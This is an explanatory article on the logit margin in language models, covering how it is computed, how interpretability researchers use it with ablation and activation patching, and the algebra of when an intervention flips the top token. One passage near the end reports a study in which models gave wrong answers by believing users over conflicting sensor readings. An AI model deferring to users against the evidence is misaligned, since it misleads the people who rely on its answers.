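# Logit Margin: Measuring How Close a Language Model's Token Choice Is to Changing

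## What the logit margin measures

The logit margin measures how firm a language model's choice of the next token is. Language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The logit margin is the chosen token's logit minus the largest logit among the other tokens. When the margin is narrow, a small shift in the model's internal values may be enough to give another token the highest score, whereas a wide margin would take a large shift. Researchers use the margin to compare how firm different choices are, and to tell when deliberately changing the model, such as by switching off one of its parts, has altered the choice.

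Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a model might assign a logit of 12.0 to "Paris", 9.5 to "London", 8.0 to "Rome", 7.0 to "the", and far lower logits to every other token. (These numbers are illustrative.) The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest, which here is 12.0 − 9.5 = 2.5.

### From the prompt to the logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token of the prompt. Each layer then computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. At any depth, a token's vector is therefore the sum of its original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It may be a few hundred numbers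 long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, after the last layer. Two operations turn that vector into logits, and the first is the final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard size. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a form called LayerNorm, in which the model subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by a scale computed from the vector itself, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen3 models use a simpler form, RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean.

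The other operation is the unembedding, a multiplication by a large matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Write h for the normalised vector, w_v for the row belonging to token v (its unembedding vector) and b_v for a bias, which many models leave out. The logit of token v is then

$$z_v = w_v \cdot h + b_v .$$

A token gets a high score when the final vector points in a similar direction to the token's unembedding vector, and an even higher score when the unembedding vector is also long.

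Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}} .$$

For the four logits above, this gives "Paris" about 90.3%, "London" 7.4%, "Rome" 1.7% and "the" 0.6%. The decoding rule determines how a token is chosen. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the largest logit, which is also the most probable one because the softmax preserves the ranking. Other rules draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, sometimes after discarding the unlikely tokens; *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists the common variants. A positive margin for "Paris" guarantees that greedy decoding will choose it, but with plain random sampling from the same logits, roughly one run in ten would produce a different token without any change in the model.

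A single logit means very little. If every logit rose by 3, each exponential in the softmax would grow by the same factor, the factor would cancel, and the probabilities would not change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes logits as having an arbitrary baseline. A logit of 12.0 for "Paris" is therefore uninformative without the other tokens' logits, and any sensible measure of how firm the token choice is has to be a difference between logits.

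### The definition and its two uses

For a chosen token c, the logit margin is

$$m = z_c - \max_{j \neq c} z_j .$$

The token that attains the maximum is the strongest competitor, here "London". The other tokens do not affect m, so if the logit of "Rome" rose from 8.0 to 9.4, m would still be 2.5.

A margin of m means that the chosen token is e^m times as probable as its strongest competitor, because dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the sum in the denominator. A margin of 2.5 therefore makes "Paris" about 12.2 times as probable as "London". The margin alone does not determine the probability of "Paris". If "London" were the only other token in the vocabulary, a margin of 2.5 would give "Paris" 92%. If a hundred tokens all had a logit of 9.5, the same margin would give "Paris" about 11%, and greedy decoding would still output it. Whether 2.5 is a large margin depends on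 the model, because models differ in the scale of their logits, and on the temperature, a number that divides all logits before the softmax and so rescales every margin.

Two different quantities go by this formula, and they differ only in what c stands for.

In one, c is the predicted token, the one with the largest logit. The margin is then the gap between the largest and second-largest logits, so it is never negative and is zero only in a tie. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) uses this margin to find the positions in a greedily decoded text where a small internal disturbance might lead the model to generate different text. *MARS* (2026), a paper on a technique for speeding up text generation, defines "logit margin" as the same gap.

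In the other, c is a reference token that the researcher chooses, typically the correct answer. A positive margin means that the reference token ranks first, and a negative one means that another token ranks above it. *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the reference token is not in first place, its strongest competitor is the first-place token, not the second-place one. The table applies this to each token of the Paris example.

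| Token taken as c | Logit | Probability | Strongest competitor | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 12.0 | 90.3% | London | +2.5 |
| London | 9.5 | 7.4% | Paris | −2.5 |
| Rome | 8.0 | 1.7% | Paris | −4.0 |
| the | 7.0 | 0.6% | Paris | −5.0 |

Confusing the two uses can hide the flip a researcher is looking for. If a change to the model swaps the top two logits, so that "London" has 12.0 and "Paris" 9.5, the predicted token's margin is still 2.5, even though the prediction has gone from "Paris" to "London". The margin of "Paris", however, has gone from +2.5 to −2.5. To detect a flip, one therefore has to choose c on the original run and keep it fixed. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) also distinguishes the current top token's lead over second place from the margin of a fixed reference token, which is positive exactly when that token is still the top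 choice (ties aside).

### Margins in classification, and why a margin is not correctness

The formula is much older than language models. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, used it to explain a puzzle about boosting, a method that trains many simple classifiers one after another and combines them in a weighted vote. On a dataset named "letter", a vote among five decision trees already made no errors on the training examples, yet adding more trees kept reducing the error on new examples, from 8.4% with five trees to 3.1% with a thousand.

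Schapire and colleagues argued that counting training errors ignores how decisive each vote was. They defined the margin of an example as the weight of the votes for the correct label minus the largest weight for any single incorrect label. With five trees, about 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5; with a hundred, none did. They also reasoned that small changes to the voting weights are unlikely to change the label assigned to an example with a large positive or negative margin, and most later uses of the margin rest on this intuition. They proved that larger training margins tighten an upper bound on the error, but conceded that the bounds were too loose for practical predictions.

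*On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines* (Crammer and Singer, 2001) based a training method for another family of classifiers on a margin generalised to problems with many labels. *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (2024) uses the expression given above for neural networks, with class scores in place of votes. A language model picking its next token is a classifier whose labels are the vocabulary, so the same expression applies to its logits. Unlike the 1998 margin, which stays between −1 and 1 because vote weights add up to one, a logit margin has no upper limit.

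In that literature c is always the true label, so by definition the margin is positive exactly when the classification is correct. When c is the predicted token, a large margin means only that the model's choice would be hard to change, not that it is correct. For example, suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Sydney" a logit of 13.0 and "Canberra" 9.0. "Sydney" is wrong, but its margin is 4.0, well above the 2.5 for "Paris".

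The converse case matters just as much in practice. A model can be right by a hair, and *FragileFlow* (2026) takes such correct-but-fragile predictions as its subject. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), which examines how rewording a multiple-choice question breaks a correct answer, treats the margin of the correct option as a "decision reserve" and declines to read it as a measure of competence. That seems the right reading. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) shows such a reserve running out. Its models had to pick the right candidate from a list, and as the list grew from 5 candidates to 160 the margin of the right one shrank in all three models tested, falling below zero for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini. (The scores behind this result are log-probabilities of a whole short answer, normalised for its length, and not the logits of one token, but the subtraction is the same.)

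A reference margin comes closer to measuring correctness, but still doesn't fully capture it. Fan and colleagues computed margins for correct answers to eight kinds of scientific question, comparing Qwen3 models with their own modified version. The modified version had a higher mean margin on all eight tasks at both model sizes. It also gave exactly correct answers more often, 17.8% against 10.1% at the smaller size. At that size, however, the two sets of margins overlapped heavily on most tasks. The researchers also fed the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer before measuring each margin (teacher forcing), so an early mistake could not affect later positions, as it can when the model writes freely.

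A negative margin does not always indicate a factual mistake. In the Paris example, the token "the" might begin "the city of Paris", so a model that scored "the" above the reference token "Paris" would give "Paris" a negative margin without getting the fact wrong. For the same reason, a small margin need not indicate uncertainty about the facts. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai note that many low-margin tokens have no semantic importance; the model may be choosing between two ways of saying the same thing.

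### Why studies of a model's parts need such a number

Much of the interest in logit margins comes from interpretability, the attempt to work out which parts of a network produce a given behaviour. Researchers who use margins regularly use four terms from that field.

Ablation means disabling part of a model and observing how the model's behavior changes. The researcher replaces the part's output with zeros or with its average value over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

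Activation patching is a more targeted version that takes its replacement values from another run of the same model. For example, a researcher could run the model on "The capital of Italy is", save the output of one layer, and insert it while the model processes "The capital of France is". If the logit of "Rome" rises and that of "Paris" falls, the layer carries information about which country the prompt names. The result of zeroing the same layer would be harder to interpret, because zeroing could also damage what the layer contributes to grammar or to predicting that a city name should come next.

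A circuit is a set of components that together account for a particular behaviour, such as recalling capitals. Researchers usually test whether the set is enough to produce the behaviour, but they seldom claim that it is the smallest such set.

An attribution assigns a share of an output to each part of the model or each word of the input. The simplest kind relies on the residual stream being a sum of the components' contributions. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), a study of how models match verbs to their subjects, multiplies each component's contribution by the unembedding matrix to find how much that component raised or lowered each logit. The final normalisation complicates this calculation, and Elhage and colleagues set it aside in their own analysis.

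All of these methods need a score for the output, and checking only whether the model still gives the same answer works badly. Suppose that ablating one attention head (a unit that copies information between positions in the text) lowers the logit of "Paris" from 12.0 to 10.8 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The model still outputs "Paris", so a researcher who records only the output would call the head irrelevant, even though it supplied 1.2 of the 2.5 logits by which "Paris" was ahead. If ablating a second head has the same effect, and the two effects add, the margin falls to 0.1 and the answer is still "Paris". Ablating a third head worth only 0.2 then changes the output to "London", and that head appears to be the one that mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that yes-or-no measures can make significant contributors look unimportant, and can make one contributor among many look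 solely responsible because it happened to push the model over the threshold.

Probability is continuous, but it responds unevenly to changes in a logit. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. Logit differences avoid this problem because each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the unembedding maps that output linearly to the logits, apart from the effect of normalisation. When several measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda put the most trust in the logit difference, which is the gap between the logits of two tokens chosen in advance. The logit margin is also a difference between two logits, but its second token is whichever one is the strongest competitor.

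## Choosing the tokens to compare

To compute a logit margin, a researcher has to choose which token to follow, what to compare it with, and where in the text to compare them. An intervention can appear to change the model's answer under one reasonable version of the margin but not under another.

### Predicted or correct token

The margin can detect a flip only if c is the token that ranked first in the clean run (the run on the original input with nothing altered). If the goal is to see whether an intervention helped or hurt the correct answer, c has to be the correct token instead.

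Many studies avoid the choice by keeping only the items that the model answers correctly, for which the predicted token and the correct token are the same. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) follows the model's top prediction but traces circuits only on correct answers. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, filter their questions in the same way before measuring how medical models' margins depend on individual columns of weights. On a wrongly answered question, the correct token's margin starts below zero, and they argue that a further fall would mix the intervention's effect with the existing error. They measure accuracy on the full set, because accuracy on the filtered questions starts at 100% and no intervention could raise it.

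Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the wrongly answered questions in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* because they want to predict how far an intervention shifts the score of a reference answer relative to a competitor. They can measure this shift whether the margin falls from 3.0 to 1.0 or from −1.0 to −3.0. Filtering out these questions seems necessary only when a researcher wants to describe a fall in the margin as the weakening of a correct answer.

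### Recomputed or fixed competitor

After an intervention, the researcher can identify the strongest competitor again, which gives a recomputed margin, or keep comparing c with the strongest competitor from the clean run, which gives a fixed-competitor margin. Suppose an intervention changes the logits in the Paris example as follows.

| Token | Clean run | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 12.0 | 8.5 |
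| London | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Rome | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| the | 7.0 | 9.0 |

The token "the" now has the largest logit, so greedy decoding outputs "the" and the recomputed margin is 8.5 − 9.0 = −0.5. "Paris" still leads "London", the strongest competitor in the clean run, by 8.5 − 8.0 = +0.5, so a researcher who compares only those two tokens would wrongly conclude that the model still outputs "Paris". The two margins also give different effect sizes. The fixed-competitor margin fell by 2.0, or 80% of its clean value of 2.5, whereas the recomputed margin fell by 3.0, or 120%.

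The disagreement can only go in this direction. Write z′ for the logits after the intervention and k for the strongest competitor in the clean run. The two margins are

$$F' = z'_c - z'_k, \qquad m' = z'_c - \max_{j \neq c} z'_j .$$

Token k is one of the tokens over which the maximum runs, so the maximum is at least z′_k. Subtracting a larger number leaves a smaller result, and therefore

$$m' \le F' .$$

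The two are equal when no token other than c has a larger logit than k after the intervention. In the clean run they are equal by definition, both being m, so the inequality also orders the two drops:

$$m - m' \;\ge\; m - F' .$$

A fixed-competitor margin thus understates the drop whenever a new competitor takes over. If it falls below zero, the recomputed margin is below zero too, and c has certainly lost first place. If it stays positive, c may or may not have kept first place. (At exactly zero, two tokens tie. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, does not count ties as flips, and notes that they are frequent in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format.)

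The same inequality means that fixing the competitor may overstate the gain when an intervention increases the margin. Shreyas and colleagues, who fix the competitor, note that the drops they report are lower bounds and that the rises they report for some models on one set of biomedical questions are upper bounds.

### Why researchers fix the competitor anyway

The usual reason is that researchers want to take derivatives of the margin. Rerunning a large model to test every part takes a lot of compute, so they often use derivatives to estimate which parts would have the largest effects, then test only those. A derivative requires a smooth quantity, and the maximum in the recomputed margin is not smooth.

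For example, suppose we apply the Paris intervention gradually, at a strength t that runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (full), and each logit changes linearly with t. The lead of "Paris" over "London" is then 2.5 − 2t, and its lead over "the" is 5 − 5.5t. The recomputed margin is the smaller of the two. It falls at a rate of 2 until t reaches about 0.71, where the logits of "the" and "London" are equal. It then falls at a rate of 5.5 and reaches zero at about t = 0.91. The margin has no derivative at the point where the two logits are equal, because its slope changes abruptly there, leaving a kink in the graph.

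Shreyas and colleagues point out that a Taylor expansion, which predicts a function's value from its derivatives at one point, breaks down at such kinks. In the Paris example, the slope in the clean run predicts a margin of 2.5 − 2 = +0.5 at full strength. This prediction is correct for the fixed-competitor margin but off by one logit for the recomputed one. Fixing the competitor gives a margin that a derivative can describe, but it doesn't help the derivative account for "the", because both margins have the same slope at t = 0.

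Xu and colleagues had another reason for leaving out the maximum. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers each send a token to a few of their subnetworks, called experts. Replacing one expert can cause later layers to select different ones, and the logits may then jump. The researchers wanted to predict these jumps, so they fixed both tokens beforehand to prevent a changing competitor from adding other irregularities.

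The argument from derivatives no longer applies once the researcher has run the altered model, because the run produces every logit and finding the new maximum takes almost no computation. Shreyas and colleagues needed gradients only for an initial screening. For the later measurements, they argue instead that comparing the same two tokens before and after makes each question its own control. That is a good reason to report the margin for the fixed pair, but if the claim is about what the model would output, the researcher should also report the recomputed margin.

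### The case for a named pair

The main advantage of a logit difference is that it isolates one question. Neither of the two tokens it compares has to rank near the top.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a standard task of this kind. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store, followed by "John gave a bottle of milk to", and should continue with "Mary". To do this, it must at least predict that a name comes next and pick the name that has appeared only once. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" measures only the choice of name. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, a component that raises both names' logits equally has no effect on this difference. It could, however, have a large effect on the margin of "Mary" if the strongest competitor were an ordinary word such as "the".

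Makelov and colleagues found a positive difference in GPT-2 Small on more than 99% of prompts. The difference averaged about 3.5, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 33 times as probable as "John".

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) observes that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of a particular alternative, called the foil. An explanation that names the foil can leave out factors that affect both outcomes equally. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) applies this idea to next-token prediction, to find which input words led the model to predict a target token instead of a named foil.

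The explanation then depends on the foil, which can be hard to choose. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example that thirst explains why Elmo drank water instead of nothing, but not why he drank water instead of tea. Similarly, a component that accounts for the logit margin between "Paris" and "London" might contribute nothing to the margin between "Paris" and "the".

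### What a named pair can miss

A named difference is never smaller than the recomputed margin, by the same proof as before, so a third token can take first place while the difference stays positive. If the second named token was not the strongest competitor to begin with, the difference may also drop by more or less than the margin does. In the clean Paris example, raising "Rome" from 8.0 to 9.0 would cut the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" by 1.0 without changing the margin, because "London" would still be ahead of "Rome".

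Yavuz reports real cases in which a third token won. The experiments used two-step questions, such as one leading from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris, and compared the first token of the final answer with the first token of the intermediate one. Patching 12 neurons with their values from a run on the first step alone often shifted the model towards the intermediate answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, the intermediate token overtook the final one in 10 of 11 questions, but the model's output began with the intermediate answer in only 9. In the remaining case, the pair was "Germany" and "Einstein", but the output began "Albert Einstein was", so neither of the compared tokens came first.

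That miss is fairly harmless, since the model did move to Einstein. Setting a different group of neurons to zero produced a more serious miss. On a question about the Mona Lisa, the intermediate answer was "Leonardo" and the final answer was "Italy", but the model wrote "France". No value of the logit difference between "Italy" and "Leonardo" could have shown that the model would write "France".

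An average over many prompts can hide such cases. When Makelov and colleagues patched GPT-2 Small along one direction in the residual stream, the logit difference between the two names fell by an average of 111.5%, where a 100% drop would be a tie. But the model predicted the other name in only 45.1% of patches. Very large drops on a minority of prompts may have raised the average, some other token may have ranked first on some prompts, or both. These explanations can't be distinguished from the two figures alone.

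The other drawback is that a difference can change because either of its logits moved. In Yavuz's experiments across three models, patching raised the intermediate answer's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the final answer's by 3.7. Zeroing the other group of neurons lowered the final answer's logit by 5.4 and raised the intermediate answer's by 2.7 (by only 0.5 in Qwen3-1.7B). Both interventions shrink the difference, but zeroing does so mostly by lowering the final answer's logit, while patching also substantially raises the intermediate answer's.

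Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case in which this produces a false positive. A researcher may start from a run on an altered prompt, where the wrong answer has a high score, and look for activations that restore the right one. A patch that only disrupts the model tends to even out its predictions. This lowers the wrong answer's score, so the difference improves even though the patch has restored nothing. They advise checking each answer's logit or log-probability. Log-probabilities seem safer because raw logits have an arbitrary baseline.

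Recording which token ranked first in every run also helps. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) recommends reporting the change in top-token accuracy alongside the change in logit difference, because in two of its experiments ablation shrank the logit difference while accuracy hardly changed.

### The full vocabulary or a set of answers

The competitor can also be the token with the largest logit among a list of possible answers, a compromise between naming one competitor and searching the whole vocabulary. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) does this for completing three-letter acronyms, subtracting the largest logit among the other capital letters from the logit of the correct letter. In multiple-choice tests, the list is usually the option letters. With only two options, this restricted margin equals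 the logit difference from a named competitor.

Comparing fewer tokens can lower the highest competing logit but never raise it, so a restricted margin is never smaller than the full-vocabulary margin. After the Paris intervention, a margin restricted to the three city names would be +0.5, even with the competitor recomputed, because "the" isn't on the list. The restricted margin is the wrong measure if the model writes freely, but the right one if the test picks the highest-scoring option and ignores every other token, because the margin then changes sign exactly when the recorded answer changes, except in ties.

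The list needs care because an implausible option can become the competitor. Shreyas and colleagues added a fourth option, "contradictory evidence", to a dataset whose original answers were yes, no and maybe. It was never correct, but it was the strongest wrong option on 16 to 17% of questions. They measured those questions separately and found almost the same effects as on the others. To avoid too narrow a list, Xu and colleagues chose their competitor from the option tokens plus other tokens with high scores in the clean run.

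Another variant replaces the maximum with an average. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies models that report their confidence in one of ten classes, and subtracts the mean logit of the nine other classes from the originally chosen class's logit. A mean has no kinks, but it detects flips poorly because a single rival can overtake c while the rest pull the average down. In the Paris example after the intervention, the other three logits average 8.0, so "Paris" has a lead of +0.5 even though another token now has a higher logit. The study also reports how often the top token changed, which captures the flips that the average misses.

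### Which position in the text

The position has to be one where the model is about to give its answer. After "The capital of France is", that is normally the last position of the prompt, but a model that tends to begin with "The answer is" will give "Paris" a low logit there, even if it would name the capital correctly later in its response. Researchers can prevent this by writing the opening of the response themselves. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* measures immediately after a prefix in JSON, a structured data format, so the next token has to start the answer.

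The two answers must also differ at that position. If the candidates are "New York" and "New Delhi", and "New" is a token of its own, both answers have the same first token. The comparison should then use the next position, with "New" already in the context.

### Spelling variants and longer answers

A vocabulary often contains several tokens for what a reader would consider the same answer, such as "Paris" with and without a leading space. If these had logits of 12.0 and 11.0, the ordinary definition would give a margin of 1.0, and a flip between them would be of no interest. Let A be the set of acceptable tokens. The margin of the answer as a whole is

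$$m_A = \max_{v \in A} z_v - \max_{u \notin A} z_u ,$$

which is 2.5 if "London" is the strongest competitor outside A. Greedy decoding outputs an acceptable token exactly when m_A is positive, apart from ties.

One could instead add the probabilities of the variants, which corresponds to giving the set a combined score of log Σ e^{z_v}. This suits random sampling, where any of the variants might come up, but not greedy decoding. For example, three variants with logits of 9.0 each have a combined score of about 10.1, which is higher than a logit of 9.5 for "London", but greedy decoding would still output "London". It is simplest to avoid variants and long answers, as Makelov and colleagues did by using only names that are single tokens.

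Yavuz compares only the first tokens of longer answers, which takes little compute but leaves the later tokens unmeasured. Fan and colleagues' teacher-forced margins cover every position of the reference answer, but averaging them can hide a negative margin. For example, margins of 6.0, 5.0 and −0.3 have a mean of about 3.6, even though greedy decoding would choose a different token from the reference at the third position.

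The smallest margin is more informative because, ignoring ties, greedy decoding reproduces the whole reference answer if and only if that margin is positive. If the first margin is positive, greedy decoding produces the first reference token. The context for the second token is then the same one in which the researcher measured the second margin, and the same reasoning applies to each later token.

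Comparing answers that are several tokens long requires log-probabilities instead of logits. Once the answers diverge, their later tokens follow different contexts, and logits from different contexts have no common baseline.

### Matching the margin to the question

| Research question | Token to follow | Compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| How close is greedy decoding to choosing another token here? | The predicted token | The strongest competitor in the full vocabulary |
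| Has an intervention changed the output? | The token predicted in the clean run | The strongest competitor in the full vocabulary, recomputed after the intervention |
| How far is the correct answer from gaining or losing first place? | The correct token, or the best of its variants | The strongest token that is not a variant of it, recomputed |
| Which parts of the model are worth testing, judging by derivatives? | A token chosen in the clean run | The strongest competitor in the clean run, kept fixed |
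| Does a component favour one particular answer over another? | The first named answer | The second named answer, with each logit or log-probability also checked separately |
| Has the recorded answer to a multiple-choice question changed? | The option chosen in the clean run | The strongest of the other options, recomputed |
| Would greedy decoding write the whole reference answer? | Each reference token, with the earlier ones supplied | The strongest competitor at each position; take the smallest margin |

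## Deriving the condition for a flip

An intervention flips the output if some competing token gains more on the chosen token than it trailed by at the start. Comparing the gain with the initial gap also leads to guarantees that the output won't flip, and to an estimate of how far the model's internal vectors can move before it does.

### The exact condition

With z and z′ again standing for the logits before and after an intervention, write Δ_v = z′_v − z_v for the change in token v's logit. The chosen token c starts with the largest logit. It loses first place if and only if some other token j ends up above it:

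$$z'_j > z'_c \iff z_j + \Delta_j > z_c + \Delta_c \iff \Delta_j - \Delta_c > z_c - z_j .$$

The left side of the last inequality is the amount that j gained on c, and the right side is the gap j had to close. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) state this condition as a proposition in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* and acknowledge that it is only an algebraic rearrangement. They used it to study why one model can write different text in two number formats, but the proof holds whatever causes the logits to change.

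The intervention in the previous section lowered the logit of "Paris" by 3.5. The table compares each competitor's gain with its original gap.

| Competitor | Gap behind "Paris" in the clean run | Change in its own logit | Gain on "Paris" | Overtakes "Paris"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 2.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | No |
| Rome | 4.0 | −1.0 | 2.5 | No |
| the | 5.0 | +2.0 | 5.5 | Yes |

"London" and "Rome" gained on "Paris" even though their logits fell, because the logit for "Paris" fell further. Only "the", which had started furthest behind, overtook "Paris". If several tokens had met the condition, the one whose gain exceeded its gap by the most would have ranked first, because that excess equals z′_j − z′_c. Subtracting each gain from its gap gives 0.5 for "London", 1.5 for "Rome" and −0.5 for "the". The smallest of these is the recomputed margin.

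Du and colleagues assume that each set of logits has a unique maximum. If two tokens tie for first place, the output depends on the decoding software's tie-breaking rule, such as taking the token with the lower vocabulary index. Yavuz doesn't count a tie as a flip, but Kalita and Singh (2026) do in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* Counting ties is safer when the aim is to guarantee that no flip occurs.

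### Guarantees from the size of the change

A researcher needs the change in every logit to apply the exact condition, and anyone who has those changes can check directly which token now ranks first. The condition is more useful when the researcher knows only a limit on the size of the changes.

Suppose that no logit changes by more than D. In the worst case, c falls by D while a competitor rises by D, so the competitor gains 2D. The smallest gap that any competitor has to close is the margin m. No flip can therefore occur if

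$$m > 2D, \qquad D = \max_v |\Delta_v| .$$

A similar guarantee uses the Euclidean norm of the change, ‖Δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For any two numbers a and b, (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), so

$$\Delta_j - \Delta_c \;\le\; |\Delta_j| + |\Delta_c| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_j^2 + \Delta_c^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\| ,$$

and no flip can occur if m > √2 ‖Δ‖. Kalita and Singh prove this for image classifiers and show that no constant smaller than √2 would work. In the Paris example, if "Paris" fell by 1.25, "London" rose by 1.25 and nothing else changed, the two would tie. Both 2D and √2 ‖Δ‖ would then equal 2.5, exactly the clean margin.

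Which guarantee is stronger depends on how the change is spread over the vocabulary. If a single logit changes by 1, the Euclidean guarantee requires a margin above about 1.4, whereas the guarantee based on the largest single change requires one above 2. But the Euclidean norm combines changes over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that have no chance of ranking first. When Du and colleagues changed the number format of a small model, its 32,000 logits typically changed by only about 0.026 each, yet the norm was 4.63, so the Euclidean guarantee would require a margin above 6.5. The largest single change can also be misleading because, as they note, it usually belongs to an outlier outside the top two tokens.

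The output may stay the same even when the margin is too small for these guarantees to apply. In the Paris intervention, if no other token's logit changes, 2D is 7.0 and √2 ‖Δ‖ is about 6.2. Both are well above the margin of 2.5, and the output does flip. If "the" had risen to 8.0 instead of 9.0, the two quantities would be 7.0 and about 5.7, still far above the margin, but "Paris" would have stayed first with 8.5.

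A researcher can remove some of this slack by subtracting the same constant from every logit change before measuring its size. This works because a shift shared by every logit leaves all the gaps unchanged. For the original Paris intervention, the best constant is −0.75, halfway between the largest fall and the largest rise. Subtracting it reduces 2D from 7.0 to 5.5.

These guarantees follow from algebra, so measured changes cannot confirm them. Suppose a researcher runs a model on a thousand prompts before and after an intervention, selects the prompts whose margin exceeded √2 times the measured ‖Δ‖, and finds that none of them flipped. No other result was possible, so the finding provides no evidence about the model. Kalita and Singh make this point about their own inequality and use the check only to test their code.

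Predicting a flip requires a limit on ‖Δ‖ that doesn't come from the run being predicted. Kalita and Singh estimate one from separate calibration images. They apply a set of small alterations to each image, record √2 times the largest resulting ‖Δ‖, and use one of the higher recorded values as a threshold for new images. With 99 calibration images, for example, using the 95th smallest value gives at most a 5% chance that a new image's margin will exceed the threshold and one of the alterations will still flip its label. This bound may not hold if the new image isn't statistically interchangeable with the calibration images.

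### From a margin to a distance

Interventions usually change the vectors inside a model, so it helps to know how far a vector can move before the output flips. The simplest case is the final normalised vector h, from which the model computes each logit as w_j · h + b_j. If h moves by δ, the gap between c and j becomes

$$(z_c - z_j) + (w_c - w_j)\cdot\delta .$$

The gap closes fastest when δ points in the direction of w_j − w_c. It then shrinks by ‖w_c − w_j‖ for each unit that h moves, so the shortest move that produces a tie has length

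$$d_j = \frac{z_c - z_j}{\|w_c - w_j\|} .$$

The points where c and j tie form a flat surface (a hyperplane), and d_j is the perpendicular distance from h to it. The surfaces for all competitors together enclose the region where c ranks first, which *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) describes as a convex polytope (a shape with flat faces and no indentations). The distance to a flip is therefore the smallest d_j over all competitors. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derived this formula for linear image classifiers as part of a method to find the smallest change to a picture that alters its label.

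A lower-ranked token can have a nearer boundary than the runner-up. Suppose the runner-up has a gap of 2.0 and its unembedding vector differs from that of c by a vector of norm 0.5. Its boundary is then 2.0 / 0.5 = 4.0 away. If the third-ranked token has a gap of 3.0 and its difference vector has norm 1.5, its boundary is only 3.0 / 1.5 = 2.0 away. Moving h by 2.0 directly towards this nearer boundary reduces the runner-up's gap by at most 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0, so the runner-up's logit would still be at least 1.0 below that of c when the third token's logit equalled it.

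When two tokens have very similar unembedding vectors, most movements of h change their logits by nearly the same amount, so even a small gap between the logits can be hard to close. Finding the nearest boundary requires comparing d_j across the whole vocabulary. This takes little computation because the squared norm in the denominator expands to ‖w_c‖² + ‖w_j‖² − 2 w_c · w_j.

The distance to the nearest boundary is measured in the direction that reaches it soonest, and a change of the same length in most other directions reduces the margin far less. Suppose h has 4,096 coordinates, the nearest boundary is 2.0 away, and we add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate. The noise vector will have a length of about 6.4, more than three times the distance to the boundary. But its component towards that boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the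 noise would cross it only if that component were 20 standard deviations above its mean.

Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, found a large difference of this kind in real models. They gave language models sensor readings that conflicted with the user's claims, and the models often answered wrongly because they believed the user. Changes to the models' internal vectors based on a geometric analysis flipped 80.2% of the wrong decisions, whereas random changes flipped fewer than 0.4%.

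The distance to the boundary only accounts for changes in the top-ranked token. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) instead measures how far the final vector can move before the whole probability distribution changes too much.

### What the final normalisation changes

An intervention on the residual stream takes effect before the final normalisation. Write x for the residual-stream vector at that point and d for its number of coordinates. With RMSNorm, leaving out the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the normalised vector is

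$$h = g \odot \frac{x}{\sigma(x)}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}} ,$$

where g is a vector of learned weights and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The weights can be absorbed into the unembedding vectors by defining w̃_v = g ⊙ w_v. If there are no token biases, the logit of v is then w̃_v · x / σ(x). The mean subtraction in LayerNorm is linear too, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that it can be absorbed in the same way without changing any logit.

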